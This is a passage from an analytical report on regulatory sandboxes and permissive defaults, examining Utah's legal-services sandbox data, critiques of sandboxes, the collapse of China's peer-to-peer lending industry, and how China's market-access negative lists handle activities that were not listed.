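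Utah sorts providers into low, moderate and high levels by how far they depart from ordinary legal practice. At the low level, lawyers deliver the service. At the moderate level, a nonlawyer or software does the work, and a Utah lawyer oversees its development and checks quality. At the high level, a lawyer has little or no continuing involvement. Moderate and high providers report monthly, and low ones report quarterly. For each service they record the dates, the type of legal problem, the price, the outcome and any complaint, which is far more than the FCA collects on its sandbox firms' customers.

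By January 2024 the court had authorised 51 of 105 applicants, and 33 providers had reported data. Together they had delivered 76,216 services, up from 612 in February 2021. The regulator had received 14 complaints, nine of which concerned one of the three harms. Its three quality audits found no evidence of material or substantial harm.

### What 14 complaints can prove

The published complaint rates contain errors. Cornett and colleagues repeat a figure from the regulator's activity report for January 2024 that one service in 4,011 led to a complaint. But 14 complaints in 76,216 services is about one in 5,444. The published rate would fit 19 complaints, so either the count or the rate is wrong. The researchers also say that clients complained about less than 0.01% of services, which is too low whether there were 14 complaints or 19.

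| Complaints | One complaint per | Share of services |
|---|---|---|
| 14, the reported total | 5,444 services | 0.018% |
| 9, the harm-related complaints | 8,468 services | 0.012% |
| 19, the number implied by the published rate | 4,011 services | 0.025% |

All of these rates are tiny, and correcting them makes little difference. The larger problem is that few victims may complain. Economists call legal advice a credence good because buyers often can't judge its quality even after receiving it. Two of Utah's three harms are especially hard for the victim to see. A tenant who was never told about a right to compensation doesn't know there was anything to claim. Someone who paid for an unnecessary document may be happy with it.

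Applying the earlier correction for unreported cases to Utah's nine harm-related complaints among 76,216 services gives a harm rate of about 0.12% if one victim in ten complains, 1.2% if one in a hundred does, and 12% if one in a thousand does. Nobody knows which of these is closest, so the complaint count is consistent with both an excellent service and one that regularly fails its clients.

Many of the services were also too recent to judge, or their effects would take too long to appear. The total number of services doubled between December 2022 and January 2024, so clients had received about half of them within those 13 months. In 15 of the first 18 months with data, the most common service was end-of-life planning, which includes wills. A mistake in a will may surface only after the client dies, and the heirs then have to discover it.

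In March 2023, after critics objected that waiting for complaints was too passive, Utah's Supreme Court ordered providers to survey every client. Providers must ask how likely the client is to recommend the service, on a scale from 0 to 10, and how the client benefited from it. The surveys will reach dissatisfied clients who would never file a complaint, but they will miss those who are satisfied with bad advice. A question about benefits is also poorly suited to detecting harm.

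Audits can find such cases because the auditor can recognise an error that the client missed. The provider collects 20 case files and removes the clients' names. Two Utah lawyers with experience in that area of law then review the files independently, without knowing which provider they come from. If the three audits covered 20 files each, the lawyers examined 60 of the 76,216 services. Under the earlier rule of three, 60 clean files put an upper bound of 3/60, or 5%, on the rate of substantial harm. That bound assumes the files were drawn at random from all services, but three providers at the moderate level collected these files themselves.

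Better evidence seems affordable for a scheme that delivers tens of thousands of services a year. Utah charges a provider $2,000 for an audit and passes the money on to the auditors. At that price, 30 audits would cover 600 files for $60,000. If the regulator chose the files at random and found no harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm would fall to 0.5%.

Utah's results provide very little evidence about the most radical model, in which software gives legal advice without a lawyer behind it. The court authorised only one provider at the high level, and it withdrew before launching a service. Lawyers, their employees or form-filling software with a lawyer's involvement delivered about four fifths of all services.

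But nobody can show that conventional law firms do better. Cornett and colleagues note that no one systematically tracks equivalent data on traditional legal services or makes them available for research. Without those data, the regulator can't follow its own principle of judging risk against the existing alternatives. Many of the sandbox's clients may otherwise have had no help at all, in which case even a mediocre service could have left them better off.

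The four-date yardstick can't be applied to Utah, because the published record contains no credible warning of widespread harm to measure from. The court changed the scheme twice. In 2023 it tightened entry and added background checks on the people who own or finance providers. In 2024 it ordered providers to leave if they were not reaching underserved people in Utah. It made these changes because of feedback, largely from the state bar, and a shortage of staff, rather than harm found in the data. The regulator had also stopped accepting applications for a time, which probably limited exposure, though that was not the purpose.

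In early 2025 the regulator removed its archive of monthly reports from its website and put up a single table with fewer figures. It later resumed monthly publication, but with limited data and no archive. Without the old reports, outsiders will find it harder to tell when a complaint rate began to rise in a future case.

### Self-selection, sponsorship and cost

The American law professor Hilary Allen raises several of these problems in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the most sustained critique of sandboxes. She first points out that firms volunteer, so a regulator learns nothing from firms that designed their products to comply with existing law and don't need a trial, or from firms that deny the law applies to them. Missing the second group is more serious for late harm, as the Canadian dates show, because a firm that stays out of a regulator's sight is more likely to cause the damage.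 Regulators then choose among the volunteers, often with few published criteria, which narrows the sample further.

Allen's second argument is that an agency takes on some responsibility for a firm's success when it chooses the firm and helps it through a trial. The agency hears mostly from the firm, may come to see the market as the firm does, and can end up promoting the firm instead of supervising it. It may then hesitate to share bad news with other regulators. Allen recalls that the 2008 financial crisis happened partly because separate agencies failed to discuss risks that cut across their fields.

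The claim that firms capture the regulators who run sandboxes rests mainly on an argument about incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it. Allen cites Sarro's observation that Canadian regulators had the legal power to stop unregistered platforms, but that using it might have undermined their efforts to appear innovation-friendly. Ontario's regulator has a legal duty to consider promoting innovation. In Utah, some of the scheme's leaders worried that providers were presenting authorisation as an endorsement from the court. But the court later ordered some authorised providers to leave the scheme, which a captured agency would be unlikely to do.

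Sandboxes also take a lot of resources to run well, because each firm needs individual attention. Allen cites a 2019 report by a United Nations office and a Cambridge research centre, in which almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources their sandboxes would need. The report also found that regulators could resolve most questions raised by sandbox tests without a live test. Utah's sandbox had too few staff, relied on volunteers for key recommendations and subjected applicants to long delays. Some schemes need fewer resources but attract very few firms. Australia's first fintech sandbox did not require firms to obtain individual authorisation, and it drew only seven participants between 2016 and 2020 (Didenko, 2021, *A Better Model for Australia's Enhanced FinTech Sandbox*).

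Cross-border trials have fared worst. The Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators formed in 2019, invited firms to test a product in several countries at once. Applications opened in October 2020, and each firm had to meet the entry criteria of every country where it wanted to operate. Thirty-eight firms applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. When Allen wrote, there had been no second round. Regulators could learn very little from two tests about harm that crosses borders, even if the low pass rate reflected careful screening. That gap matters for a business like FTX, whose failure hurt customers in many countries.

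Allen criticizes proposals for AI sandboxes, partly because she doubts that generative AI is useful enough to justify relaxing any rules. Those doubts relied on the errors and weak business demand of 2024 and are now out of date. Her points about self-selection, sponsorship and cost do not depend on those doubts.

### The case for supervised trials

Defenders of sandboxes acknowledge many of these risks. Brian Knight, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, told Maryland legislators in 2022 that sandboxes could harm competition and consumers, but that good design could reduce those dangers and keep the benefits. The law review article *The Sandbox Paradox* discusses one of these risks, the privilege a firm gains when it receives regulatory relief that its competitors lack. In *The Legal Innovation Sandbox*, Ford and Ashkenazy (2022) think a sandbox for legal services could serve the public interest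 and widen access to justice if regulators implement it well. They consider sandboxes especially suitable for closed or over-regulated industries, which describes legal services better than cryptoassets.

Sandbox supporters' most persuasive reply to Allen is that a regulator learns more from supervised trials than from no trials. Even a biased sample of real customers provides some information, which Allen concedes may be valuable. The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, whom Allen quotes at length, adds that a regulator can adjust a sandbox quickly when new risks appear, whereas a statute takes years to change.

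How convincing this reply is depends on what would have happened without the sandbox. In Utah, most of the new services would have been illegal, and the state would have had no figures on their prices, outcomes or complaints. The sandbox's record is incomplete, but it is better than what exists for conventional law firms. In Canada, the realistic alternative for several years was platforms operating without registration, and setting conditions one firm at a time was better than that.

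Allen suggests that a regulator could instead keep its rules in force and set up an office where firms explain their products and ask for guidance. She thinks much of the learning attributed to sandboxes comes from such conversations. She is probably right about questions of how a technology works or which rule applies to it. But regulators can't learn from these conversations how often customers misunderstand a product or how many receive bad advice, because somebody has to observe real use to find that out.

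Sarro's study found that close contact with the platforms did not lead Canadian regulators to anticipate unfamiliar risks. This gives reason to doubt another assumption in the defenders' argument, that a regulator who sees more will act sooner. Sarro suggests that anyone designing a sandbox should decide in advance how to monitor products after firms leave it and when general rules must replace individual waivers. He would also stop treating innovation as a goal in its own right and use sandboxes to test new ways of protecting consumers, so that officials would not have to choose between a firm's success and its customers' safety.

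## What happened when China left peer-to-peer lending open?

The sandboxes in Britain, Canada and Utah let a regulator watch some of the firms. China let online peer-to-peer (P2P) lending grow without requiring a trial or a financial licence, and had no rules written for it until 2015. Within a few years it had the largest P2P market in the world. By the end of 2020 the government had shut down the whole industry, and savers were still owed hundreds of billions of yuan.

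### From matching to guaranteeing

In its original form, a P2P platform only matches borrowers with savers. A borrower applies on a website, the platform assesses the risk, and one or more savers put up the money. The platform earns a fee, and if the borrower defaults, the savers bear the loss. China's first platforms, CreditEase and Paipaidai, opened in 2006 and 2007, soon after Britain's Zopa.

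Many people in China wanted to borrow or lend this way. The state held deposit rates down, and its banks preferred to lend to state-owned enterprises and large private companies, as Ding, Kavuri and Milne explain in *Lessons from the rise and fall of Chinese peer-to-peer lending* (2020). Only 14% of small firms reported having a bank loan or line of credit. Commercial banks paid savers about 3.3% a year, while most platforms offered between 12% and 24%.

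Savers liked the returns but not the risk of default. They were used to investment products that state-owned institutions would rescue, according to McKinsey's *What today's shake-out in China's peer-to-peer lending market means for fintech*. Huang's *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China?* (2022) places the turning point after 2012, when platforms competed harder for savers' money and began promising to repay the principal if a borrower defaulted. Inexperienced savers believed these promises, so a platform that refused to make them risked losing business. By 2016 almost every platform had become a shadow bank, a business that does a bank's work outside the banking rules.

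A platform that guarantees repayment owes savers their money whether or not the borrower pays, just as a bank does. It needs reserves to keep that promise, and many platforms built them by pooling savers' money. Platforms also began to make loans themselves and sell them on, so savers no longer had contracts with borrowers. *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation?* (Chen, Deakin and colleagues, 2021) reports an executive's account of one such business. The platform employed more than 10,000 people to find customers offline. It charged borrowers about 30% a year, packaged the loans into investment products and paid savers about 10%, and it had to cover defaults from the difference.

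A bank that guarantees loans must hold capital and submit to supervision. But most platforms had registered as consultancies, and in mid-2014 their average registered capital was 23.7 million yuan ($3.8 million). If a platform with that much capital guaranteed 1 billion yuan of loans, losses of 2.4% would exceed its capital.

The guarantee also hid the harm. As long as a platform repaid savers as promised, they had nothing to complain about and could not tell whether the money came from good loans or, as in a Ponzi scheme, from later investors. The difference became visible only when new money stopped arriving, and by then the losses had built up.

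### Why the state waited

Ding and colleagues give two reasons for the government's restraint. It wanted a new source of finance for small firms, especially after a 2011 crisis in informal lending in the city of Wenzhou. It also thought the industry was too small to be dangerous. Even in July 2018, P2P loans equalled only 0.7% of total bank loans, and officials believed that in the worst case they could close the industry down. China had treated other economic reforms as experiments it could end. Deng Xiaoping had said that the state could close the country's stock exchanges and reopen them later.

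The state deliberately permitted peer-to-peer lending first and planned to correct problems later, but it overestimated what closing a platform would achieve. Closure would not bring back money that borrowers had failed to repay or owners had stolen.

Officials also knew very little about the business. Chen and colleagues held 27 interviews and group discussions between April 2017 and December 2018, of which 11 included fintech executives and the rest were mainly with lawyers, judges, officials and industry specialists. They heard in Wenzhou that even in 2015 the China Banking Regulatory Commission knew little about what the platforms were doing. Platforms did not have to register with a financial regulator. The commission did not know how common the guarantees were or who backed them, so it could not tell who would lose money if borrowers defaulted. International bodies offered little help.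 As late as 2017 the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, saw both positive and negative implications in P2P lending.

### Ezubao

The Ezubao fraud changed the government's mind. The platform operated from July 2014 until the authorities shut it in December 2015, and about 95% of the projects it offered to investors were fake. Its advertising and endorsements made it seem government-backed, and about 900,000 people invested. Thousands of them protested in the streets after it collapsed.

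Published figures for the money involved in Ezubao range from 38 billion to 75 billion yuan, probably because they measure different things. Ding and colleagues give a trading volume of 74.6 billion yuan, which would count the same money again whenever an investor reinvested it. McKinsey's figure of 59.8 billion yuan is closer to what Ezubao took in. Huang lists 38 billion yuan as unpaid at the collapse. Huang's figure is the best estimate of what investors lost, because a Ponzi scheme returns part of what it collects to earlier investors.

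### Growth during the response lag

The first credible warning about P2P lending came in 2014 at the latest, because 395 platforms had failed or run into trouble by the end of that year. It could be dated earlier, since Chen and colleagues cite an editorial in the Chinese business publication Caixin saying it was well known between 2012 and 2015 that many platforms were illegally taking deposits. In April 2016 the government required platforms to keep customers' money with a bank or other financial institution, and the main rules followed in August. The response lag was therefore at least 16 to 20 months, and about four years if the warning dates from 2012.

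McKinsey estimates that outstanding P2P loans grew from 100 billion yuan in 2014 to 1.3 trillion in June 2018. (Other estimates for mid-2018 range from 1.06 to 1.49 trillion.) If the 2014 figure is for the end of the year, loans doubled about every eleven months. At that rate, by the earlier delay formula, they would roughly triple during a lag of 16 to 20 months. The true increase was probably larger, since annual lending grew about eightfold between 2014 and 2016. Annual lending grew nearly a hundredfold between 2012, when platforms lent only $3.2 billion, and 2016.

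The table's lending figures come from Ding and colleagues for 2014 to 2016 and from Chen and colleagues for 2017 to 2019. Its running totals of failed platforms also come from Ding and colleagues.

| Year | New lending (US$ billion) | Investors caught in failed platforms, total so far | Loans caught in failed platforms, total so far (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 38 | 63,000 | 6.8 |
| 2015 | 147 | 272,000 | 16.8 |
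| 2016 | 310 | 454,000 | 26.6 |
| 2017 | 415 | 576,000 | 33.2 |
| 2018 | 273 | 2,154,000 | 176.7 |
| 2019 (failures to mid-year) | 140 | 2,162,000 | 177.2 |

The table's running totals are too low. They must have left out Ezubao, which alone had more investors than the table shows for all failed platforms by the end of 2015. Even with Ezubao's 38 billion yuan added, about two thirds of the loans caught in failed platforms were on platforms that failed in 2018. Lending also rose by about a third in the year after the main rules appeared, so exposure kept growing after the first binding measure had ended the response lag.

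In the first half of July 2018 alone, more than 50 platforms defaulted, with estimated losses of 35 to 40 billion yuan. In Hangzhou, where many platforms had their offices, so many people wanted to complain that the authorities opened two sports stadiums to receive them. The government then moved from regulating the industry to winding it up. Only three platforms remained in early November 2020, according to Caixin's *China's 4-Year Crackdown Leaves Just Three P2P Lenders Standing* (2020), and on 27 November the banking regulator announced that none were left.

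In August 2020 the regulator's chairman, Guo Shuqing, said that failed platforms still owed investors more than 800 billion yuan ($115 billion). That was about 60% of all the P2P loans outstanding two years earlier. By February 2021 police had recovered just over 80 billion yuan in assets. The authorities were still pursuing old cases in August 2026, when Caixin reported the arrest of a biotechnology company's controlling shareholder over a lending business that had collapsed nearly a decade before. By the standard used for the other cases, China did not catch this harm in time.

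Sources also disagree about how many platforms there were. *Monitoring Fintech Firms* (Chen, Hu and Zhang, 2023) counts 6,887 founded up to 2019, including those that had closed, and gives a peak of 3,798 operating at the same time in late 2015. Caixin's *Fintech Focus* gives 3,383 in January 2016, and Ding and colleagues give 2,595 for 2015. The regulator's figure for the peak is much higher, at about 5,000, and probably includes platforms that had stopped trading or that the tracking websites had missed. A peak between 2,600 and 3,800 has the best support.

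### How late rules may have hastened defaults

The rules of August 2016 required platforms to return to introducing borrowers to lenders. They banned platforms from taking deposits or guaranteeing loans, and required them to register with the local financial authority. A person could borrow no more than 200,000 yuan through one platform and 1 million yuan across all platforms. For a company, the limits were 1 million and 5 million yuan respectively.

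In 2012 these rules might have kept platforms honest without much disruption. By 2016 most platforms could comply only by dropping the promise that had attracted their savers. An executive told Chen and colleagues that the caps would be "devastating" for many platforms, especially those that lent large sums to property developers. Registration was even harder. A lawyer in Shenzhen said that it seemed to need approval from seven government departments, and that platforms had to deposit money with a bank that had a local branch. Small banks did not qualify and large ones were not interested, so even platforms that tried to comply could not find one. The deadline slipped from June to December 2018, and in April 2019 the media reported a new registration plan that the government never officially published.

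Chen and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty may have encouraged borrowers to default. Someone who expects a platform to disappear has less reason to repay it, because it may never be able to sue. Savers had a similar reason to withdraw their money quickly. As they did, platforms ran short of cash and failed, which frightened savers elsewhere.

The evidence for this effect is only suggestive. Many of the interviewees worked in the industry and had an interest in blaming the rules. Credit was also tightening and the economy was slowing in 2018, so more borrowers would have defaulted anyway. Some of the losses also predated the rules, since platforms running Ponzi schemes already owed more than they had.

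The rules also pushed some platforms into short-term "cash loans", with annual interest that could exceed 1,000% in extreme cases, according to Caixin. Regulators responded in 2017 by capping interest and fees at 36%, and later that year stopped licensing new microloan companies.

### Distance from the regulator

Chen, Hu and Zhang looked for evidence that closer supervision would have saved platforms. Their sample covered 5,984 platforms between 2007 and 2019, of which 4,802 had collapsed. They measured each platform's driving distance to the city's financial office, which averaged about 18 kilometres, because they expected officials to visit nearby platforms more often and learn more about them. They then estimated how the chance of collapse in a given year varied with that distance, controlling for the platform's registered capital and safeguards, the city's economy, the province and the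 year.

More distant platforms collapsed more often, but the difference was small. The estimated change in the yearly probability of collapse is roughly

0.011 × ln(new distance / old distance)

A platform twice as far away was therefore about 0.8 percentage points more likely to collapse, compared with an average probability of 26.6% a year. For a platform 10% farther away, the difference was about 0.1 points. The researchers say in their abstract that a 10% increase in distance raises the likelihood of collapse by 10.2%, which does not follow from this estimate.

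Distance might not be the cause, since a fraudster may choose an office far from the authorities. The researchers therefore looked at two kinds of event that platforms did not control. In October 2016 the Hangzhou government moved its offices about six kilometres. Platforms that ended up farther away became more likely to collapse than a comparison group, starting in the second year. That was 2018, when failures hit Hangzhou hard, and most of the comparison group was in other cities, so a citywide shock could explain the difference. Platforms that the move brought closer showed no significant change. This makes a citywide shock less likely, but it also counts against the theory, which predicts that those platforms should have become less likely to collapse.

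The other event was the opening of a subway station within one kilometre of a platform's office, which made visits easier. Collapse rates fell after such openings, while stations between one and four kilometres away had no significant effect. But a new station might also help a platform by making its office easier for staff and customers to reach, so this result does not isolate the effect of supervision.

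Other results support the researchers' explanation. Local leaders were less likely to inspect distant platforms, and distance mattered less where the province spent more per platform on financial supervision. It also mattered less after August 2016, when the new rules made local offices clearly responsible. Among platforms that collapsed, those farther away were more likely to end in fraud and less likely to close in an orderly way.

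Closer supervision probably helped, but having an official nearby was not enough to save an industry in which about three quarters of all platforms had collapsed by October 2019. The study compares different degrees of weak supervision, so we cannot infer from it what a proper licensing system would have achieved.

### The United Kingdom

Britain also began with light oversight. Until April 2014, P2P platforms came under the Office of Fair Trading, the consumer credit regulator. A platform needed a licence and had to pass a basic fitness test, but nobody supervised it continuously afterwards.

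The FCA then took over and required platforms to obtain authorisation. They had to show that they had adequate resources and a suitable business model, keep customers' money separate from their own, and arrange for someone to keep collecting loan repayments if they failed. The capital requirement was small; in an example from the FCA's rulebook, a platform with £3 billion of loans needed £1.9 million. That would be far too little for a bank, but British platforms left the risk of default with investors. The FCA concentrated on making sure investors understood that they bore this risk and that the scheme protecting bank deposits did not cover them.

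Authorisation did not keep every platform in business. By November 2018, 30 of the 133 British platforms on one industry list had closed or left P2P lending, though some may not have lost investors' money. After consulting from 2016 to 2018, the FCA published stricter rules in 2019. Every platform had to keep a manual for winding down its business, have proper controls to back up its claims to investors, and manage conflicts of interest. It also needed independent risk management and internal audit, though a small platform could combine these with other roles.

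Britain took nine years from Zopa's launch to introduce its first dedicated rules, about as long as China. It could wait that long without serious harm because its market was still small. Ding and colleagues cite figures from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance that are comparable across the two countries, though lower for China than those in the table. British platforms lent $0.75 billion in 2013, the year before the FCA began regulating them, and Chinese platforms lent $201 billion in 2016. China's population, about twenty times Britain's, accounts for only part of the gap. Between 2013 and 2017, lending doubled about every eight months in China and every sixteen months in Britain.

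The United States acted earlier. Its first platforms opened in 2006, and in November 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered one of them, Prosper, to stop selling loan investments that it had not registered as securities. Only Prosper and LendingClub survived the cost of complying. American savers got detailed disclosures but little choice of platform. Institutions eventually supplied about two thirds of the two platforms' funding.

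### Was it just fraud and weak policing?

The Chinese case might reveal little about the effects of permissive rules if the losses came from ordinary crime. Fraud was already illegal, and so was taking deposits without a licence. Ding and colleagues report that around 896 platforms got into trouble in 2015, more than half of them because of fraud. Owners also seem to have responded to the threat of punishment. *The failure of Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms* (He and Li, 2020) found that owners of failing platforms were much less likely to run off with investors' money shortly before major political events, perhaps because they expected the police to be more alert. Light oversight in Britain before 2014 led to nothing comparable, which also supports the objection.

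But fraud does not account for most of the failures. Huang classifies 6,292 of them by cause:

| Recorded cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Owner closed the platform | 40.4% |
| Owner absconded | 19.4% |
| Shortage of cash | 18.5% |
| Platform stopped operating | 13.8% |
| Fraud investigation | 6.3% |
| Moved to another business | 1.6% |

Absconding and fraud investigations together make up about a quarter of the cases. Their share of the money was probably larger, because Ezubao was one of the biggest platforms. Some owners who closed quietly may also have been hiding fraud. Even so, many platforms seem to have failed because they had guaranteed more than they could pay, which doesn't require criminal intent.

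Weak policing is also hard to separate from the permissive default. Police usually learn of a fraud from its victims, and a Ponzi scheme's victims are satisfied until it collapses. A licensing authority doesn't have to wait for complaints, because it can ask who owns a platform, where the money is and who will pay if borrowers don't. China would have needed many more officials to do this well. Several of Chen and colleagues' interviewees admired the FCA's sandbox, but a lawyer among them thought that China's regulators were too overloaded and too afraid of blame to run one.

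Licensing alone doesn't explain Britain's better record. Britain also had fewer platforms, better credit records and more professional investors, and its savers had other places to put their money. But preventing the Chinese losses did not require unusual foresight. The average loan ran for six to eight months, so a six-month trial might have ended before most borrowers were due to repay. But the platforms offered savers the guarantee from the start, and an official who read the offer could have recognised that they were acting as banks.

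## How do negative lists handle activities that nobody had listed?

China's P2P platforms grew in an unplanned gap in the rules, whereas a negative list creates such gaps deliberately. If an unlisted activity turns out to be harmful, the government's options depend on who can change the list. A government that wrote its own list can add the activity whenever it likes, but one that agreed its list in a treaty may have to renegotiate with the other countries before it can restrict something it promised to leave open.

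China offers the fullest record of the domestic kind. It has one list for market access, which applies to Chinese and foreign businesses alike, a second with extra restrictions for foreign investors, and a third for foreigners who sell services into China from abroad. (Chinese scholars have since borrowed the device for draft AI laws.)

### How China's market-access list works

China tried out the market-access list in four cities in 2016 and extended it to the whole country in 2018 (Caixin Global, *What's Off Limits in China's Newly Revised Negative List for Investment*, 2021). All types of businesses can enter markets outside the list on an equal basis, and local governments may not draw up competing lists (Pudong government, *Negative list updated to further ease market access*, 2025). An investor in a new industry that is not on the list only has to complete routine steps such as registering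 the business, according to a local guide from the Xinyang government, *上天梯《市场准入负面清单（2025 年版）》政策解读*. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that leads work on the list, describes this in a published interview as giving businesses the "residual" right to decide (*国家发展改革委有关负责人就《市场准入负面清单（2025 年版）》答记者问*).

China's market-access negative list is less permissive than its name suggests, because most of it is an index to the country's prior-approval rules. The current text, the NDRC's *市场准入负面清单（2025 年版）* (2025), has 106 items. Six are outright prohibitions, and the other 100 are activities that need a government licence, from running a hotel to launching a rocket.

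Four of the six prohibitions also draw on other documents. One covers every ban on market entry in Chinese laws, regulations and decisions of the State Council, the country's cabinet; an appendix lists 153 of these. Another bars investment in anything that a separate industrial catalogue marks for elimination. A third adopts local lists of what businesses may not do in protected ecological zones and major farming areas, and a fourth repeats bans from a catalogue for internet businesses. Officials can therefore close an activity to investment without rewording the list, for example by amending the industrial catalogue.

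The foreign-investment list is much shorter. By June 2026 it had 29 items, none of them in manufacturing, according to Economic Information Daily's *稳外资新政发布 教育、金融、医药等成开放重点* (2026). The government is opening some of the remaining sectors one place at a time. For example, foreigners may wholly own hospitals in nine places and enter certain biotechnology businesses in three free-trade zones and Hainan. These pilots resemble a sandbox more than a permissive default, since officials can watch the first hospitals before changing the national rule. The government also intends to refine the third list, which covers cross-border services, under a five-year plan reported in Xinhua's *China unveils 2026-2030 services trade development plan, vows further opening up* (2026).

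### What the revisions added and removed

The market-access list had 151 items in 2018, 123 in 2020, 117 in 2022 and 106 in 2025. This decline exaggerates how far China has opened its markets. In the latest revision, the number of items fell by 9%, but the national restrictions under them fell by only 3.5%, from 486 to 469. Finance shrank from nine items to three, but Huld, in *2025 China Market Access Negative List*, points out that the drafters mostly merged the old entries into broader ones. The only finance restriction they lifted completely was the requirement for senior executives of certain institutions to get approval before taking up their posts.

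Some removals did loosen the rules. Television producers no longer need approval to set up, and engravers of official seals now notify the authorities instead of applying for a licence. The NDRC also dropped the approval that telecoms companies had needed before a trial of a new type of service, though they still need their ordinary licences. The trial approval had let officials see unfamiliar services before the public could use them.

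The additions are more informative about late harm, because they show how an activity gets onto the list after it has become a concern.

| Activity | Where the restriction came from | Place in the market-access list |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees and pooling of money by online lenders | Rules of August 2016 | Still among the prohibitions in 2025 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Bans during 2021 | Draft of October 2021 |
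| Operating drones, except the smallest | Regulation on unmanned aircraft | Added in 2025 |
| Making and selling e-cigarettes | Regulation under the tobacco monopoly law | Added in 2025 |
| Selling medicines online | Drug Administration Law | Conditions added in 2025 |

In every row, another authority or legal instrument restricted the activity first. This order is normal under the list's own rules, because an entry must rest on a law, an administrative regulation, a State Council decision or a local regulation, and provincial governments can add only temporary measures. The rule protects businesses from officials who invent barriers, but it also means the list can rarely be the first binding response to a harm. Huld notes that China had already banned flavoured e-cigarettes in 2022, three years before the new e-cigarette entry.

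Revisions are also irregular. The NDRC counts only four revisions of the market-access list, in 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2025, although a China Daily opinion article, *Revised negative list increases market access*, describes the lists as adjusted every year. The last two editions were 37 months apart. An activity that first caused concern at a random moment between them would have waited about 18 months on average for the next edition. If its users doubled every six months, their number would have grown eightfold by then. Because harms can't safely wait for a revision, other rules have to deal with them.

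### Cryptocurrency mining

China's treatment of cryptocurrency mining is the best-documented case of an activity that was open at first and later added to a negative list. Mining is the work that computers do to process transactions in currencies such as Bitcoin and earn new coins, and it uses a great deal of electricity. The dates make it possible to check what the list contributed.

In April 2019 the NDRC published a draft of its industrial catalogue that marked cryptocurrency mining for elimination. The final version, released that November, left mining out. Reuters' *China proposes cutting items on negative list for market access* (2021) reports that regulators then banned both cryptocurrency mining and trading during 2021. On 24 September the NDRC issued a notice on cleaning up the mining business, according to China Banking News. On 8 October it published a draft of the new market-access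 list. China Justice Observer's *China issues draft negative list for market access 2021* reports that the draft classed mining as obsolete production technology and prohibited investment in it.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| First credible warning | April 2019 at the latest (draft catalogue) |
| First binding measure | 2021, by 24 September at the latest |
| Listing | Draft on 8 October 2021, final edition on 12 March 2022 |

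The response lag was therefore between 20 and 29 months, depending on which 2021 measure counts as the first. The listing did not shorten it, because regulators had already imposed the ban elsewhere. The draft list appeared two weeks after the NDRC's notice, and the final edition more than five months after the notice.

Recording a ban on the list has some use, because officials everywhere must then refuse to approve the activity or process its paperwork, so a cryptocurrency mining company can't look for a city still willing to have it. The NDRC proposed only one change to the industrial catalogue at the same time, and it concerned mining, according to the South China Morning Post's *China puts cryptocurrency mining on industrial blacklist*. This suggests that the agency was acting on a decision about one industry rather than searching the economy for harmful activities.

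The planning agency had identified mining as undesirable in 2019, but the government let it continue for about two more years. The government knew about the activity but had not decided to stop it, and a list cannot substitute for that decision. The delay counts against the China Daily article's argument that yearly revisions let the government open and close industries precisely and so avoid "gray rhino events", meaning large and obvious dangers that people ignore. The article gives mining as an example of the progress made.

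### What catches an unlisted activity

If the list comes late, protection against new activities has to come from elsewhere. In China, much of it comes from licences required for new products in known fields. The 2025 list requires approval for new chemical substances (apart from those that need only notification), new food ingredients, new types of life insurance, riskier new ingredients for cosmetics, and disinfectants made with new materials. To write the entry on chemicals, the drafters only had to know that chemicals can be dangerous and that chemists would invent more of them, without foreseeing any particular one. Such entries turn part of a negative list into a positive one. They suit fields where the mechanism of harm is familiar even though the product is not, but they do not help with an activity outside every known field.

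Financial regulators also watch for certain terms in company registrations, a practice that seems to reflect the experience with P2P lending. Companies that do no financial business should not, in principle, use terms such as "P2P", "online lending" or "asset management" in their names or registered business. If one does, the registration office must inform the financial authorities, who put the company under close supervision. This form of post-market surveillance takes little effort and would catch a careless or boastful company, but it would miss a lender that registers as a consultancy, as most of the old platforms did.

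In an emergency, ministries can also impose temporary entry restrictions to guard against a sudden and major economic risk, if the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council consent. Both conditions suit a financial panic better than a late harm. A danger that builds up over several years is not sudden, and a ministry is unlikely to take it to the country's leaders before it has become large. Culture is an exception, because cultural authorities have a standing power to adjust entry rules for new industries in their field.

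Foreign investors may also face an investment security review, in which officials can block a deal or attach conditions if the investor's control of the business might endanger national security. These reviews can cover sectors that are not on any list, so they serve as a backstop for unlisted activities. Many governments have created or widened them, and the *Investment Policy Monitor*, a database kept by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, classifies them as restrictions on entry. China also makes exceptions for national security outside these reviews. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 国家发展改革委 财政部关于印发《利用外资固稳促优行动方案》的通知* (2026) promises foreign-owned firms equal access to business support except where the law or national security requires otherwise.

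But security reviewers examine who will control a business and what that owner could do with it, so they have little reason to check whether its product hurts customers. Reviews of foreign deals also exclude domestic firms, so even a strict review would not have covered Ezubao and most of the other P2P platforms, which were Chinese.

That leaves ordinary law to govern unlisted activities. The list does not cover the rules that apply to businesses once they are in the market, so an unlisted business must obey consumer, tax and criminal law just as a listed one must. The 2025 list also directs every level of government to supervise businesses after entry without leaving blind spots. How well this works depends on whether some agency regards the new activity as its responsibility. The banking regulator did not regard P2P lending as its responsibility until the industry was already large.

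### Evidence on whether the lists detect harm

There is very little evidence either way on whether negative lists help governments detect harm. The authorities instead track violations of the list. The NDRC has published 115 cases, in seven batches, and presents them as barriers that kept businesses out. In 2025 it launched a campaign to find more. An entrepreneur whom a city wrongly turns away can therefore complain through a national system, which has no equivalent for a customer harmed by an unlisted business.

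UNCTAD's database has a similar limit, since its entries on the 2025 revision do not record whether anyone was safer afterwards. The database classifies policy changes as more or less favourable to investors, and UNCTAD states that this classification implies no judgement of a measure's merit. The revision therefore appears twice, once as a liberalisation and once as a set of new restrictions on drones, e-cigarettes, online medicines and non-commercial websites.

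Additions to the lists show that some activities needed restriction after they had entered the market, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of new activities that entered unlisted and caused no trouble. Nobody publishes that figure, and it might be very large. A researcher could get closer to a failure rate by sampling new business types from company registrations, following them for ten years, and recording which ones regulators later restricted, when, and after how much damage.

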